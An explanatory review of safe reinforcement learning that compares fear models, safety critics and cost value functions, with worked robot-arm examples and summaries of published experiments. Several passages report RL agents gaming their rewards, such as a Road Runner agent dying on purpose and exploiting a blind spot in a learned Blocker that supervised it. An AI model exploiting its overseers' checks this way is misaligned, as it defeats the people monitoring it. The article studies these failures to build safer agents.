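# Fear models, safety critics and cost value functions in reinforcement learning: what each estimates, what each guarantees and how far each can be trusted

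## What has to be specified before danger can be estimated

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid certain situations, such as a collision or a fall, while collecting that reward. One common approach is to train another model alongside the agent to estimate how dangerous the current situation is, and to use that estimate to restrict what the agent does. Researchers call such models fear models, safety critics or cost value functions, among other names. All of them use methods from ordinary reinforcement learning. They also require a designer to make some decisions first, most importantly what counts as a disaster and how much risk of it is acceptable.

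### A robot arm and a carton of milk

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot arm learning to get a carton of milk out of a fridge, because mistakes in this task take work to fix. If the carton tips over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before training can continue.

The state is a description of the situation at one time step, here the angles of the joints and the positions of the gripper and carton. An action is a command to the motors. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. After each action the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to the outcome. Here the reward could be 1 when the carton reaches the counter and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the closed fridge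 to the end. If the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the arm got there, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. He also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second looks about two seconds ahead. Danger is discounted in the same way, so for that agent a spill ten seconds away carries about 0.6% of the weight of a spill now.

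### Values, and two ways to learn them

The value function V^π(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and then follows π. Most danger estimates have the form of a Q-function because the practical problem is usually deciding whether to allow a particular action.

Values at neighbouring moments have to agree with each other. What the arm can expect now is the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever it lands, and this is the Bellman equation:

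$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ the action π takes there, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over chance.

An agent can learn these values by Monte Carlo estimation. It finishes an episode, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each visited state, and moves its estimate for that state towards the total. These totals are unbiased estimates of the true values, but they vary a lot between episodes, and the agent can't update its estimates until the episode ends. With bootstrapping, the agent updates after a single step, moving its estimate for the old state towards r + γV(s′), a target that includes its own estimate for the new state, V(s′).

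Murphy's smallest worked example shows the effect of this. Three positions lie in a row before a goal worth 1, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. After the first episode, only the position next to the goal has a nonzero estimate, which is 1. The second episode gives its neighbour 0.9, and the third gives the farthest position 0.81. In this run, information about the goal spreads backwards one position per episode. In a bootstrapped danger estimate, information about a disaster spreads backwards in the same way, and so does any error in the estimates it passes through.

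Q-learning, the best-known bootstrapping method, computes its target from the highest-valued next action instead of the action the policy would take. This lets it learn about the best policy from data that another policy collected.

With a handful of states, the agent can keep its values in a table. A robot arm with a camera has far too many states for that, so a neural network computes a value from whatever input it receives. This is called function approximation. The network also returns values for states that were not in its training data, but every adjustment made for one state shifts the values of others. Training usually draws random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Each step can then be used many times, and the batches do not consist of near-identical successive moments.

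Function approximation, bootstrapping and data from another policy can together make learning unstable. Murphy reproduces a classic example with seven states and no reward, where the true value of every state is zero but the weights still grow without limit. A danger estimate learned with all three can diverge in the same way.

### The catastrophe signal

The arm's reward so far does not account for spilt milk, so the designer has to add a signal, C(s), which is 1 if the state is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

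A yes/no signal is appealing because the designer has little to specify. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that rules for keeping a robot safe are hard to write in advance, whereas anybody can see that the robot has fallen or dropped the object. The signal can come from a person who labels states, or from a sensor. For example, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) describes a chemical plant that may explode once temperature or pressure passes a threshold. In video games the software already provides the signal, and *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) counts every lost life as a catastrophe.

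Such a signal doesn't show that a failure is approaching. A carton leaning at forty degrees gets a 0, just like an upright one. Approaching danger can be recognized only by learning which states tend to precede a 1, so the data must contain some 1s. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to fail a few times. Srinivasan and colleagues have the agent fail during practice where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recorded examples of violations.

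Another objection is that a designer who cannot be trusted to write a good reward may write a bad catastrophe signal too. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei reply that people can teach a machine prohibitions from examples just as they can teach it goals. They conjecture that prohibitions carry over better between tasks, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That seems plausible, but the objection still applies to any kind of harm nobody thought to label, because an estimate trained on a signal that leaves out cracked shelves, for example, will leave them out too.

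The designer also has to decide whether a catastrophe ends the episode. Geibel and Wysotzki make their error states terminal, and so do the three robotics papers just mentioned. The signal can then be 1 at most once per attempt, so its undiscounted sum is either 0 or 1, and the average of that sum is the probability of failure. Other environments let the agent continue. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, the robot incurs a cost every time it runs into clutter. If it does so three times in one run and never in nine others, the average cost is 0.3, although only one run in ten involved a collision.

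Ending the episode also affects the task, because it cuts off all later rewards. This deters failure if those rewards are positive. But if the designer penalizes the arm slightly for each step to hurry it along, the arm can avoid further penalties by knocking the carton over at once.

### Why not just a large penalty?

The obvious way to discourage failure is to give it a large negative reward and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Geibel and Wysotzki grant that the best policy will then generally avoid the error states, but they object that the probability of failure remains unknown and that the designer cannot set it directly.

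Suppose the arm has three options. A fast grab earns 10 on average and tips the carton in 5% of attempts, a slow grab earns 8 and tips it in 1%, and staying put earns nothing and never tips it. If the penalty per spill is below 50, the fast grab is the best choice. Between 50 and 800 the slow grab is best, and above 800 staying put is. A designer who would accept a 2% spill rate could use any penalty between 50 and 800, but she can't find that range before training because she doesn't yet know the spill rates.

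Ray and colleagues report from practice that too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, while too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gives an example of excessive severity in *Island Navigation*, a small grid world with water to avoid. Penalties for early failures produced agents that kept clear of the water but never finished the task. Designers can search for the right penalty, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Position*, which is about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) count seven full training runs to reach a single target for the size of a network. They explain that a penalty sets the rate of exchange between two goals but not the level either one reaches, which is also true of the arm. For some problems, no fixed penalty yields the policy the designer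 wants.

Lipton and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which would remain even if the penalty were perfectly chosen. Suppose the arm has learned to keep the carton upright. Its new experience contains no spills, and as this fills the replay buffer, the old spills drop out. No data then keeps the network's values for risky grabs low. Each update for other states may raise them, until the arm tries a risky grab again and spills. A table would not have this problem, because each entry changes only when the agent returns to that state. A bigger buffer doesn't fully solve the problem either. Even if training draws on everything the agent has ever done, the states it now avoids make up a share of the data that shrinks towards zero. Lipton and colleagues produced this relapse in toy problems simple enough to solve by hand.

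### Reward under a budget

The usual alternative is to keep the two things apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a separate cost c beside the reward and a limit d on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Eitan Altman worked out the theory of constrained MDPs in 1999, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the prevalent formalism in the field. The cost may be the catastrophe signal itself or something graded, such as wear on a joint. The designer sets the limit d in units of cost. If the cost is the catastrophe signal, failure ends the episode and costs are not discounted, then d = 0.02 means a failure probability of at most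 2%, which is the kind of statement the fridge's owner wanted to make.

To solve such a problem, most algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty, but one that moves. The size of the penalty is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where J_r and J_c are the two expected totals above. While the cost exceeds d, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to the excess; while there is slack, it lowers λ, though never below zero. OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer sets the fine and gets whatever collision rate follows from it. Here she sets the collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine.

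In the arm example, λ starts at zero and the arm grabs fast, spilling 5% of the time against a budget of 2%, so λ rises. Once λ passes 50, the slow grab becomes the better choice, spills fall to 1%, and λ starts to fall again. The best policy within the budget is a mixture that uses the fast grab in a quarter of attempts and the slow one in the rest, which spills exactly 2% of the time and earns 8.5. This is consistent with Altman's theory, in which the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. The value of 50 also shows how much the constraint limits reward, since allowing one more percentage point of spills would add 0.5.

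The algorithm has to estimate J_c, however. *SGPC* (2026) describes current algorithms of this kind as using one network to estimate the Q-function for reward and another to estimate the Q-function for cost, then updating the policy and the multiplier in turn. The second network is a cost value function, which estimates the expected discounted sum of future costs. If it is wrong about an action, the penalty for that action will be wrong even if the multiplier is correct.

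### Four devices and two open questions

A fear model is a classifier that outputs the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. Lipton and colleagues keep states that came shortly before past catastrophes in a separate buffer, train their fear model on them, and subtract the model's scaled output from the Q-learning target.

A safety critic is a learned function of state and action that estimates the discounted probability of future failure under some policy. Srinivasan and colleagues train it by bootstrapping from a yes/no failure signal and block actions whose estimate is above a threshold.

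A recovery policy is a separate policy trained to reduce danger. It takes over when the task policy's action looks too risky. In the system of Thananjeyan and colleagues, a safety critic determines when this happens.

A conservative cost estimate is designed to overstate danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a safety critic to err in this direction, so that its mistakes lead more often to needless caution than to a crash.

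These estimates may not measure the same quantity. A fear model has a fixed horizon, a safety critic has a discount factor, and a cost value function can exceed 1, which a probability cannot. Yet *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) observes that both Srinivasan and colleagues and Bharadhwaj and colleagues define their critics as an expected sum of costs and then interpret the result as a probability. Whether that interpretation is correct depends on choices such as the discount factor and whether failure ends the episode. It also matters which policy's future behaviour the estimate assumes, because a half-lifted carton that is safe under a careful policy is in danger under a clumsy one.

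The other open question is whether any of these estimates can be trusted in states the agent has not visited. An agent that acts on its danger estimate collects little data from dangerous states, so the estimate is based on the least data where a mistake does the most harm. A network's output does not by itself reveal this lack of data. If the network is shown a carton at an angle the arm has never produced, it still returns a number between 0 and 1.

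## Training a fear model on the steps before a catastrophe

A fear model is the simplest of these estimates to train. It is a classifier that learns from labelled examples without bootstrapping, and it takes only a state as input, not an action. After a catastrophe, the last few states before it are labelled dangerous. Lipton and colleagues released the first version of their method, intrinsic fear, in 2016.

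Lipton and colleagues assume that a catastrophe takes several steps to reach. In their example, a car can't be parked now and underwater one second later. If any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state and the labels would be useless. They also assume that a good policy rarely needs to enter the states just before a catastrophe.

### The algorithm

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns its values by Q-learning. The fear model F is a second network of the same design, except that it outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a fear radius k_r, a fear factor λ and a phase-in length k_λ. Every step of training then has four parts:

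1. The agent takes an action, usually the one with the highest Q-value but occasionally a random one, and stores the step in its replay buffer.
2. The algorithm sorts past states into two further buffers. If the new state is a catastrophe, the k_r states before it go into the danger buffer. Other states go into the safe buffer once more than k_r steps have passed without a catastrophe.
3. The Q-network trains on a random batch from the replay buffer, with a target that includes a penalty for fear.
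4. The fear model trains on a batch that is half danger states, with label 1, and half safe states, with label 0.

Suppose the robot arm tips the carton at step 30 and the radius is 5. States 25 to 29 go into the danger buffer and the earlier ones into the safe buffer. If the carton tips at step 4, the whole episode counts as dangerous.

Danger states are rare, so a random batch would contain hardly any, and a classifier could be right nearly every time by outputting 0. Making each batch half danger states and half safe states prevents this, but it also raises the output above the true probability of catastrophe.

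The fear model affects behaviour only through the Q-learning target, which becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

If s′ is terminal, the target is r − λ. The published formula leaves out the discount factor, which is the same as setting it to 1. With λ = 40, moving into a state where the fear model's output is 0.3 lowers the target by 12. Bootstrapping then carries this penalty back to earlier states, as it does with any reward.

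The penalty also accumulates across danger states. With a radius of 5 and a perfectly confident fear model, an agent that walks straight into a catastrophe incurs a penalty of λ in each of the five danger states and λ again at the end, for a total of 6λ. With a radius of 20, the total would be 21λ. Lengthening the radius therefore raises the total penalty unless the designer also lowers λ.

Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable when they phased in a large fear factor. In all their experiments, the factor increases linearly from 0 to λ over the first k_λ steps. This makes sense because an untrained fear model's outputs are arbitrary, and at full strength the penalty would outweigh the reward. The printed pseudocode applies the increasing factor only at terminal states. This looks like a mistake, because the text describes phasing in the whole penalty.

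### Forgetting, and a buffer that keeps everything

The algorithm addresses the relapse described earlier, in which an arm that has learned to avoid spills drifts back to risky grabs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" here refers to how much a network loses when its training data change, not to failure states.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether forgetting causes the relapse. Their agent had learned to play the video game Pong while staying out of a forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen. A separate program blocked it from entering, so they could count attempts without any real failures. The agent still made 0.012 attempts per episode while it kept learning and chose its actions partly at random. When they removed the randomness but let learning continue, the rate was 0.079. When they froze the network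 but kept the randomness, it fell to 0.003, and with both changes it was zero. The continuing updates evidently caused the relapse. In the trained agent, the probability of a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent used A3C, a method with no replay buffer, so forgetting does not only happen when a buffer is too small.

Lipton and colleagues respond by never deleting anything from the danger buffer. The buffer stays small enough for this because catastrophes are infrequent. A thousand of them with a radius of 20 produce only 20,000 states. Since half of every batch comes from this buffer, danger states remain half of the fear model's training data however long the agent has behaved well. The Q-network can still forget, but the fear model's penalty continues to correct it.

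A permanent buffer also keeps outdated labels. Early in training, an arm may drop a carton that it could have steadied with more practice, and the states before that drop stay in the danger buffer even after the arm improves. If the arm later passes through similar states without trouble, they enter the safe buffer as well, and the model's output for them settles between safe and dangerous. But if the fear model keeps the arm away from those states, the arm never collects the evidence that they have become safe.

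### Results on toy problems and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called *Adventure Seeker* to expose forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of similar size. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off, ending the episode. The solution is to move left above some threshold and right below it. A plain DQN quickly finds a good policy, then collapses into always moving right as training continues. With a fear radius of 5, a fear factor of 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 steps, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. A factor of 40 is very large for this game, because no step earns more than 1, so one step of full fear cancels at least 40 steps of reward.

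In *Cart-Pole*, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A plain DQN settles into a constant rate of failures here too. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. For the agents that kept failing, the fear model's output was above zero only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. For the agents that survived, it was often between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Q-network learns more when the output rises gradually from mild to certain danger. With the radius set to 20, the agents far outperformed plain DQNs.

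The experiments on three Atari games used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In *Asteroids*, adding the fear model increased reward and reduced the number of lives lost. In *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road, a plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model improved rapidly. The *Freeway* result is impressive, but it mainly shows faster learning. The penalty gave the agent some feedback in a game that otherwise rewards only completed crossings.

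In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish for points and must surface for air, reward rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which the extra points outweighed the deaths. The algorithm allows this because the fear penalty, like any fixed penalty, discourages danger but doesn't limit how much of it the agent accepts. The five-step radius may also have been too short. Five steps may be enough to dodge a fish, but a submarine deep under water with five steps of air left is probably already lost.

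Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, replaying the stored catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN. This did no better than the plain DQN, and they conclude that the danger zone seems necessary. One likely reason is that replaying a catastrophe lowers the value of only the final step. Bootstrapping has to carry the information back to earlier states through the steps in between, which the buffer may no longer contain. A fear model with a radius of 20 directly covers the last twenty steps before a catastrophe.

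### Choosing the fear radius

The shortest useful radius is the number of steps the agent needs to avoid the catastrophe. For instance, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes four seconds to stop, which is 40 steps if it makes ten decisions a second. A radius of 5 would flag only the last half second, when a crash is usually certain whatever the car does. Penalizing states where a crash is already certain gives the agent little guidance, because every action there looks equally bad. A designer who doubles the number of decisions per second must also double the radius to cover the same amount of time.

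If the radius is too long, ordinary states get labelled as dangerous. In *Adventure Seeker*, a player who walks steadily right reaches about 0.75 roughly 25 steps before the fall, so a radius of 25 would flag the top quarter of the hill, where the rewards are highest. The problem is worse early in training, when episodes are short. If a *Cart-Pole* episode lasts 25 steps, a radius of 20 puts most of it in the danger buffer, including moments when the pole was nearly upright. Lipton and colleagues prove that the fear penalty reduces reward only slightly if a good policy rarely enters the danger zone. A long radius makes that less likely. A car in dense traffic, for example, is within four seconds of a possible collision nearly all the time.

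It is therefore sensible to start with a radius equal to the recovery time plus a margin, and then look at the trained model's output, as Lipton and colleagues did for *Cart-Pole*. The radius is probably too short if the output rises only in the last few steps before recorded failures, and probably too long if the output stays high through episodes that ended well. When a task has several kinds of catastrophe with different warning times, no single radius will suit them all, and a separate fear model for each may work better.

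### Labels from a person who intervenes

A fear model can't learn anything until some catastrophes have happened. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent that never caused one, even in training, so they had a person watch it play for 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something unacceptable, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

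The Blocker classifies a state and a proposed action together, and it uses no radius because the person decides when to step in. Saunders and colleagues set a low threshold for blocking to avoid missing a catastrophe, and accepted some needless interventions. They also considered only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent. This excludes losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier and there is no single action to block. Labels that cover earlier steps are more useful for such failures.

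With the Blocker, the agent never entered the forbidden strip in *Pong* and never shot its own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and it still learned to play both games well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek out the forbidden strip.

The results were worse in *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The first Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no supervision. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames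 and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

The same thing can happen to a fear model, because an agent that maximizes reward minus estimated danger will be drawn to states where the estimate is too low. The model's errors therefore soon become harmful. Intrinsic fear has one advantage over the Blocker, which received no new labels after the person left. Its fear model keeps training, and each new catastrophe adds the missing states to its danger buffer. But this means that the model is corrected only after a catastrophe has happened.

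Human labelling also takes longer as the agent improves. In Pong, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 showed an impending catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples, which took a little over four hours to collect. Once the agent had learned to avoid the strip, the ratio was about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For a game with many rooms, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of watching.

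### Labels from staged approaches to danger

A third option is to train the model on examples of approaches to danger, so that the agent doesn't have to fail and nobody has to watch it. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues compare this to a parent warning a child about a hot stove in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025). Their agent navigates by camera in a simulated world called *Sidewalk*, where certain wrong moves end the episode without any penalty. They recorded 38 short sequences in which the agent takes three steps towards such an ending and 38 in which it moves some other way, and trained a network with an external memory to tell the two apart. During training, the agent receives a penalty whenever the similarity between its last three views and the stored approaches passes a threshold.

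Without fear, episodes lasted 115 steps on average, out of a maximum of 150. A low threshold of 0.25, which triggers fear easily, raised this to 129 steps, and a threshold of 0.60 raised it to 135. With a threshold of 0.95, episodes lasted only 108 steps, fewer than without fear. An earlier design that memorized single images instead of sequences did much worse, at 61 steps. It produced a small penalty nearly all the time, so the agent did best by ending the episode early.

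The longer episodes are evidence that the agent avoids danger, but not that it has learned a useful policy. Average task reward was at most 0.001 under every setting, whereas Sanchez and colleagues cite 0.769 for methods that start from a known good policy. An agent that wanders until time runs out would also have long episodes. The approach removes the need for real failures, but someone still has to know where the danger is to stage it, and the 38 examples cover only the kinds of danger that person thought of.

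### What "fear" names in recent agents

Several research groups have since built agents around an artificial version of fear, often citing the amygdala, a brain region involved in responses to threats. Most of these agents drive cars or steer robots. The "fear" they compute is often a different quantity from the one computed by the fear model of Lipton and colleagues.

The best-known driving agent is FNI-RL (fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning). According to NTU (2024), the Singapore university that helped develop it, fear in this system stands for anticipated negative events and uncertainty, and the agent was better than human drivers at avoiding a collision when another car suddenly cut in. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how FNI-RL trains. One agent maximizes reward while keeping its accumulated fear under a limit, and an adversary tries to maximize that fear.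 *Brain-SAD* criticizes the fear signal because it depends only on the current state, so it doesn't reflect what a particular action would lead to.

Two driving agents from 2026 use nearly the same formula for fear. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define it as

$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

where ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is a measure of the model's uncertainty, and β sets the balance between them. Both come from a world model, a group of networks that predict what will happen next, which the agent can run forward several steps. Rong and colleagues also combine predicted collision risk with uncertainty over imagined futures.

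Unlike a fear model's output, this F does not estimate a probability. A value of 0.4 could mean that a crash is likely in a familiar scene, or that a crash is unlikely but the model predicts the scene poorly. That may be an advantage for deciding when to be careful, since an agent should be wary of both. But there is no observed frequency to compare F with.

σ̂ may also be a poor measure of unfamiliarity. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and both groups average the widths of those ranges. This average mostly measures how random the outcomes are predicted to be. In a situation unlike any in the training data, the networks may all predict narrow ranges and be wrong. The amount by which their predictions differ from one another is usually a better sign that data are missing.

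The driving agents use fear for more than lowering a Q-value. Hu, Huang and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier to keep average fear under a limit. When fear passes a threshold, an expert policy takes over the car, and the agent later imitates the expert's actions. The threshold drops when the world model has recently made large errors, so the expert takes over sooner on unfamiliar roads. Rong and colleagues switch between two policies, one for normal traffic and one that brakes or otherwise corrects the action in an emergency. For the normal-traffic policy, they blend fear with the output of a cost value function and limit the result.

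Hu, Huang and colleagues tested their agent on 100 recorded traffic scenes that they had modified to make other cars behave dangerously. It collided in 13.2% of them, compared with 29.0% for FNI-RL and 43.8% for SAC, a standard algorithm with no fear signal. Unlike standard SAC, their agent had also learned from an expert's interventions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fear signal.

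*"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, pairs fear with curiosity differently. It uses the two signals to constrain a ground vehicle's policy and to choose which past experiences the vehicle replays. Replaying experiences according to threat resembles the remedy that failed for Lipton and colleagues, but this system also has the constraint and doesn't rely on replay alone to prevent failures.

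"Fear" sometimes refers to a component of the system rather than a danger score. *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* (Usai and Rizzo, 2025) describes a robot control system in which an ordinary reinforcement learning agent stands in for the amygdala. The agent works with a controller that plans the robot's movements a short way ahead. According to Politecnico di Torino, where Usai and Rizzo work, the design imitates the brain's fast route for reacting to threats, which bypasses slower reasoning.

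The model most similar to intrinsic fear comes from research on people. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues model fear as a separate record of the punishment expected in each state. This record makes the agent more likely to withdraw, and later rewards cannot erase it, just as later safe behaviour cannot remove states from the danger buffer. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly fear counts against the agent's ordinary values.

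In their simulated grid world, a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced the pain the agent suffered but made it slower to reach the goal. At 0.9, the agent had trouble finding the goal at all, and because episodes ended only at the goal, it did badly on both safety and speed. The best compromise was a weight that followed the agent's recent prediction errors, starting high and falling as the surroundings became predictable. It was almost as safe as the fixed 0.5 and considerably faster. Intrinsic fear instead starts its factor at zero and raises it to a fixed maximum. Its fear model has to learn from failures before its penalties are useful, so the agent has the least protection early in training, when it is most ignorant of the dangers.

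## Training a safety critic by bootstrapping

A safety critic rates an action in a given state, so it can be used to compare the safety of two actions in the same state. A fear model can't be used this way because it rates only states. Its labels also go back only as far as the fear radius, whereas a safety critic needs no radius because bootstrapping spreads information about a failure back through the earlier steps. Geibel and Wysotzki worked out the mathematics of safety critics in 2005, eleven years before the first version of intrinsic fear appeared.

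### Risk as an expected sum of costs

Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with returns that vary a lot or are occasionally very bad. Geibel and Wysotzki instead defined the risk of a state as the probability that an agent starting there and following policy π ever enters an error state:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(C(s_t) = 1 \text{ for some } t \ge 0 \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big)$$

They then proved that this probability equals an expected sum of costs. Error states end the episode. Add one extra state in which every finished episode comes to rest, and charge a cost of 1 for the move from an error state to the resting state. All other moves are free. An episode that runs into an error state makes the charged move exactly once, so its costs add up to 1. The costs of any other episode add up to 0. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1,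 and therefore

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The agent incurs the cost on the transition out of an error state, not the transition into it, so that the formula also holds for an episode that starts in an error state.

Any algorithm for learning values can also learn the probability of an error, but only if errors end the episode and costs are not discounted. Discounting would make the expected sum of costs lower than the true probability.

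### Raising the weight on reward

Geibel and Wysotzki wanted the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays below a limit ω. Their agent keeps separate estimates of value and risk, and chooses actions to maximize a weighted difference:

$$\xi\, V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s)$$

Training starts with ξ = 0, so the agent only minimizes risk. If the risk of this policy still exceeds ω, probably no policy can meet that limit. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, retrains the agent each time, and stops when the risk exceeds ω.

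In the milk carton example, the arm at first stays put. It switches to the slow grab when ξ rises past 1/800 and to the fast grab when ξ rises past 1/50. These thresholds are the reciprocals of the earlier penalties, 800 and 50, because dividing the weighted difference by ξ gives an ordinary penalty of 1/ξ per spill. The method therefore searches over penalties, but the agent estimates the risk separately, so the designer can tell when to stop. With a 2% limit, the method would settle on the slow grab. It can't find the better mixture of the two grabs because Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable.

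They applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 time steps, the controller sets the outflow, which should stay close to 0.8. The inflow is random, and the level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. With a permitted failure probability of 10%, the outflow's squared deviation from 0.8 averaged 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method based on mathematical optimization. At 20%, the averages were 0.008 and 0.012.

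Most of this improvement probably came from feedback. The earlier method fixed all 16 outflows in advance, whereas the learned controller responded to the current level. When Geibel and Wysotzki made their own method fix the outflows in advance too, it was slightly better than the earlier method at 20% (0.010) and worse at 10% (0.062). In a harder version with limits on the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk they could reach was 6.2%. A designer who required 5% would have learned that the method couldn't achieve it at the first stage, while ξ was still zero.

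The algorithm can oscillate between policies when it discounts reward but not risk. Discounting both equally prevents this but underestimates the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki suggested keeping two risk estimates in that case, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for deciding when to stop. Later safety critics generally use only the discounted estimate.

### The critic's Bellman equation

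The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues is part of a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Its Bellman equation is

$$Q_{\text{safe}}^\pi(s,a) = C(s) + \big(1 - C(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

If s is a catastrophe, the value is 1 and later values are ignored. Otherwise, the value is the discounted average of the possible next values. Suppose a tug on the carton spills it with probability 0.2, and otherwise leads to a position with an estimated danger of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.7, the tug has a value of 0.7 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.20. Without discounting, it would be 0.28.

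A neural network computes the estimate, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The value of the next step comes from a delayed copy of the network, so the target does not shift with every update. Evidence that the delay helps comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that predicts the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024), in *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, trained survival models by bootstrapping and found that a delayed copy made the predictions more accurate and less variable.

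### Practising where failure is tolerable

In the first of SQRL's two phases, pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm. The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as success at the task. This variety gives the safety critic the examples of failure it needs. The agent picks actions that the safety critic rates just below the danger threshold ε, where a wrong estimate would change whether the action is allowed.

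In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent learns the real task while the critic restricts its actions. At each step the policy proposes several actions, the algorithm discards those the critic rates above ε, and the agent takes one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. A Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy towards actions the critic allows. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this masking keeps the discounted failure probability below ε, under assumptions that include an accurate critic.

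When the estimates for all proposed actions are above the threshold, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is therefore not a strict cap, since this fallback action may still be very dangerous. In the experiments, fallback actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode.

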